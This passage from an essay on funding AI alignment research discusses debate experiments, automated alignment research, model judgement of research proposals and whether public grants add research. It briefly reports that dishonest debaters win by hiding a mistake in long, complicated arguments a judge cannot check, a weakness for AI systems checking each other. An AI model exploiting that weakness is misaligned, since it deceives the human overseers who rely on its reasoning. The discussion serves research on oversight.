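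Irving gave the example of an experiment that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, which needed patient people but no large computers. People debated physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake, because the honest debater might suspect that something was wrong but could not find it. The same problem could affect any plan in which AI systems check each other's reasoning for a human judge, and there is still no good solution.

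Cheap research can miss problems that appear only in large models. But Irving expects behaviour to change as systems surpass human ability, and if he is right, experiments on today's frontier models can also miss problems that appear only in more capable systems. Public funders therefore give up less than it seems by leaving the most expensive experiments to companies.

### When AI does the research

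Automation could ease the shortage of researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that AI agents working on small models at Anthropic reduced all ten failures they were given. Their best methods beat those of the 28 human researchers, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve the results.

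The comparison favored the agents because each person had up to eight hours and could propose a method only once, while the agents could test an idea, look at the score and try again. The result shows that an automated search can beat an expert's first attempt, but not whether the agents would beat an expert who had as many attempts. Even so, when researchers can already measure a failure well, a funder's next dollar may achieve more if it buys computing for agents than if it pays part of a salary.

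Choosing what to research is a different skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. They asked experienced researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise the scores, then kept the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which produced 92 pairs. A human expert would agree with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

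Random guessing on 92 pairs would score about 40% to 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, so even the best model barely beat chance. Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, the results are weak evidence that models are getting worse at the task, but they give no sign of improvement.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable had made enough effort. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable wrote very little and apparently couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores. The labels also reflect what experts prefer, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed.

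Suppose, though, that the experts are right and a funder can pay for one proposal from each pair. A coin toss would pick the better one half the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time achieves a fifth of the possible improvement over the coin, and one who is right 77% of the time achieves just over half. A funder that replaced its expert reviewers with a model would lose most of the benefit of having reviewers.

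*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in research proposals that AI models write. It compared more than 90,000 of them with human researchers' work in four fields of AI, none specifically about safety. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the models had mostly found poor directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

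This is a problem for open grant calls because reviewers will no longer be able to treat good writing as a sign of careful thought. Reading the Alignment Project's 800 applications for ten minutes each would take about 130 hours. If AI helped people send in 8,000, reading them would take over 1,300 hours, and the extra applications would look as polished as the rest. AISI made most of its rejections after a short first review, the stage most exposed to this problem.

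Judging finished work could be harder still. If AI researchers found no way to align the next system, people would know, but they might miss the errors that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about. Irving, who co-wrote that paper, thinks this makes automation more dangerous for alignment than for capabilities. Engineers usually notice a mistake in capability research because it produces a weak model, and they try again, but a mistake in alignment research may stay hidden until the model does something terrible.

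Resolution hopes to limit such mistakes by automating theory, because computers can check proofs. But a correct proof about a simplified model may not apply to a real system, and Resolution accepts that choosing the right definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Its plan therefore depends on people with good judgement to direct the agents and on experiments to test the theories.

For a public funder, all this favours spending more on computing and on checking research. A programme with $10 million a year might once have hired 20 researchers at $400,000 each and spent the remaining $2 million on computing. It could now hire ten, spend $4 million on computing, and use $2 million to pay outside experts to judge proposals and repeat the most important experiments. If agents can run the experiments, the programme might produce more with half the staff. But the ten researchers would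 have to be good judges of research, and AISI already finds such people the hardest to hire. Hiring may therefore stop limiting routine work but continue to limit work that needs senior staff.

Nobody knows how long models will lag behind in judgement, so a funder should avoid fixing this split for five years. It could hold back part of the budget, as Coefficient did with Resolution, and release it for salaries or computing once the need is clear. AISI could also test models on its own records of hundreds of applications and the decisions people made about them. Once a model's decisions match the reviewers' about as often as the reviewers agree with one another, it could help with the first review.

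### Does public money add anything?

Public money adds less than its face value if it pays for work that a company or charity would have funded anyway. The UK AI Security Institute says its Challenge Fund seeks research that would not otherwise happen, but every applicant has a reason to say their project meets that condition.

When the Alignment Project began in 2025, it was hard to argue that it was replacing private money, because its first £15 million was more than Transformer found that Coefficient had given to technical alignment in all of 2024. Few rejected teams could have expected a charity to fund them instead. Philanthropy has grown a great deal since then. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year, depending on two stock market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. Even a small part of that sum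 would make it much easier for a good team to find another funder.

In that case, governments should concentrate on what donors can't easily provide, such as access to secret information about weapons. They can also provide funding that is independent of AI companies. Much of the new philanthropy will come from people and foundations that own shares in those companies, so taxpayers' money may become the main source of funding that doesn't shrink when the shares fall. It may also be the safest source for research that might hurt the companies' value.

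An evaluation could measure how much research public money adds by following the teams that narrowly missed out on funding. For example, AISI could take the 20 highest-scoring of the 41 proposals it shortlisted for the Alignment Project but rejected, and check two years later whether each team had done the research anyway. If six had, about 30% of the funded projects might also have gone ahead without the grant, and the £27 million would then have bought about £19 million of extra research.

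With only 20 teams, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which puts the extra research between about £12 million and £24 million. The funded teams also had better proposals, so they might have found other funding more easily. A funder could avoid this bias by choosing at random among proposals that reviewers rate equally, and could combine several rounds to get a more precise estimate.

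Government money that replaces private money can still increase safety research. If AISI funds a project that a charity had planned to fund, the charity can support another safety project instead. The public loses only if the private money leaves the field, for example because a company cuts its safety budget. The evaluators would therefore need to question the researchers and also ask other funders what they did with the money they saved.

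It is hardest to tell whether public grants replace work that companies would have funded themselves. According to the UK government, OpenAI describes its contribution to the Alignment Project as a complement to its own work, but outsiders can't check whether its internal budget changed. They could instead compare a company's output on subjects with and without public grants. Suppose a company publishes 20 papers a year on each of two subjects, and public grants begin for only one. If its papers on that subject fall to 12 while its papers on the other stay at 20, the grants may have replaced some of the company's work. Grants are less likely to replace company work on alignment theory, since Irving says the leading companies do hardly any.

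An evaluation should also count researchers. If total spending rises by 50% but the number of researchers rises by only 10%, spending per researcher has risen by 36%, and much of the new money may have gone into higher pay. The staff who moved from AISI to Resolution now have far more computing power, but their move added no researchers to the field. If AISI replaces them with people from outside the field, the field will have grown. Whoever evaluates the Alignment Project should therefore record where each new employee worked before, and ask the organisations that lost staff where their replacements came from.
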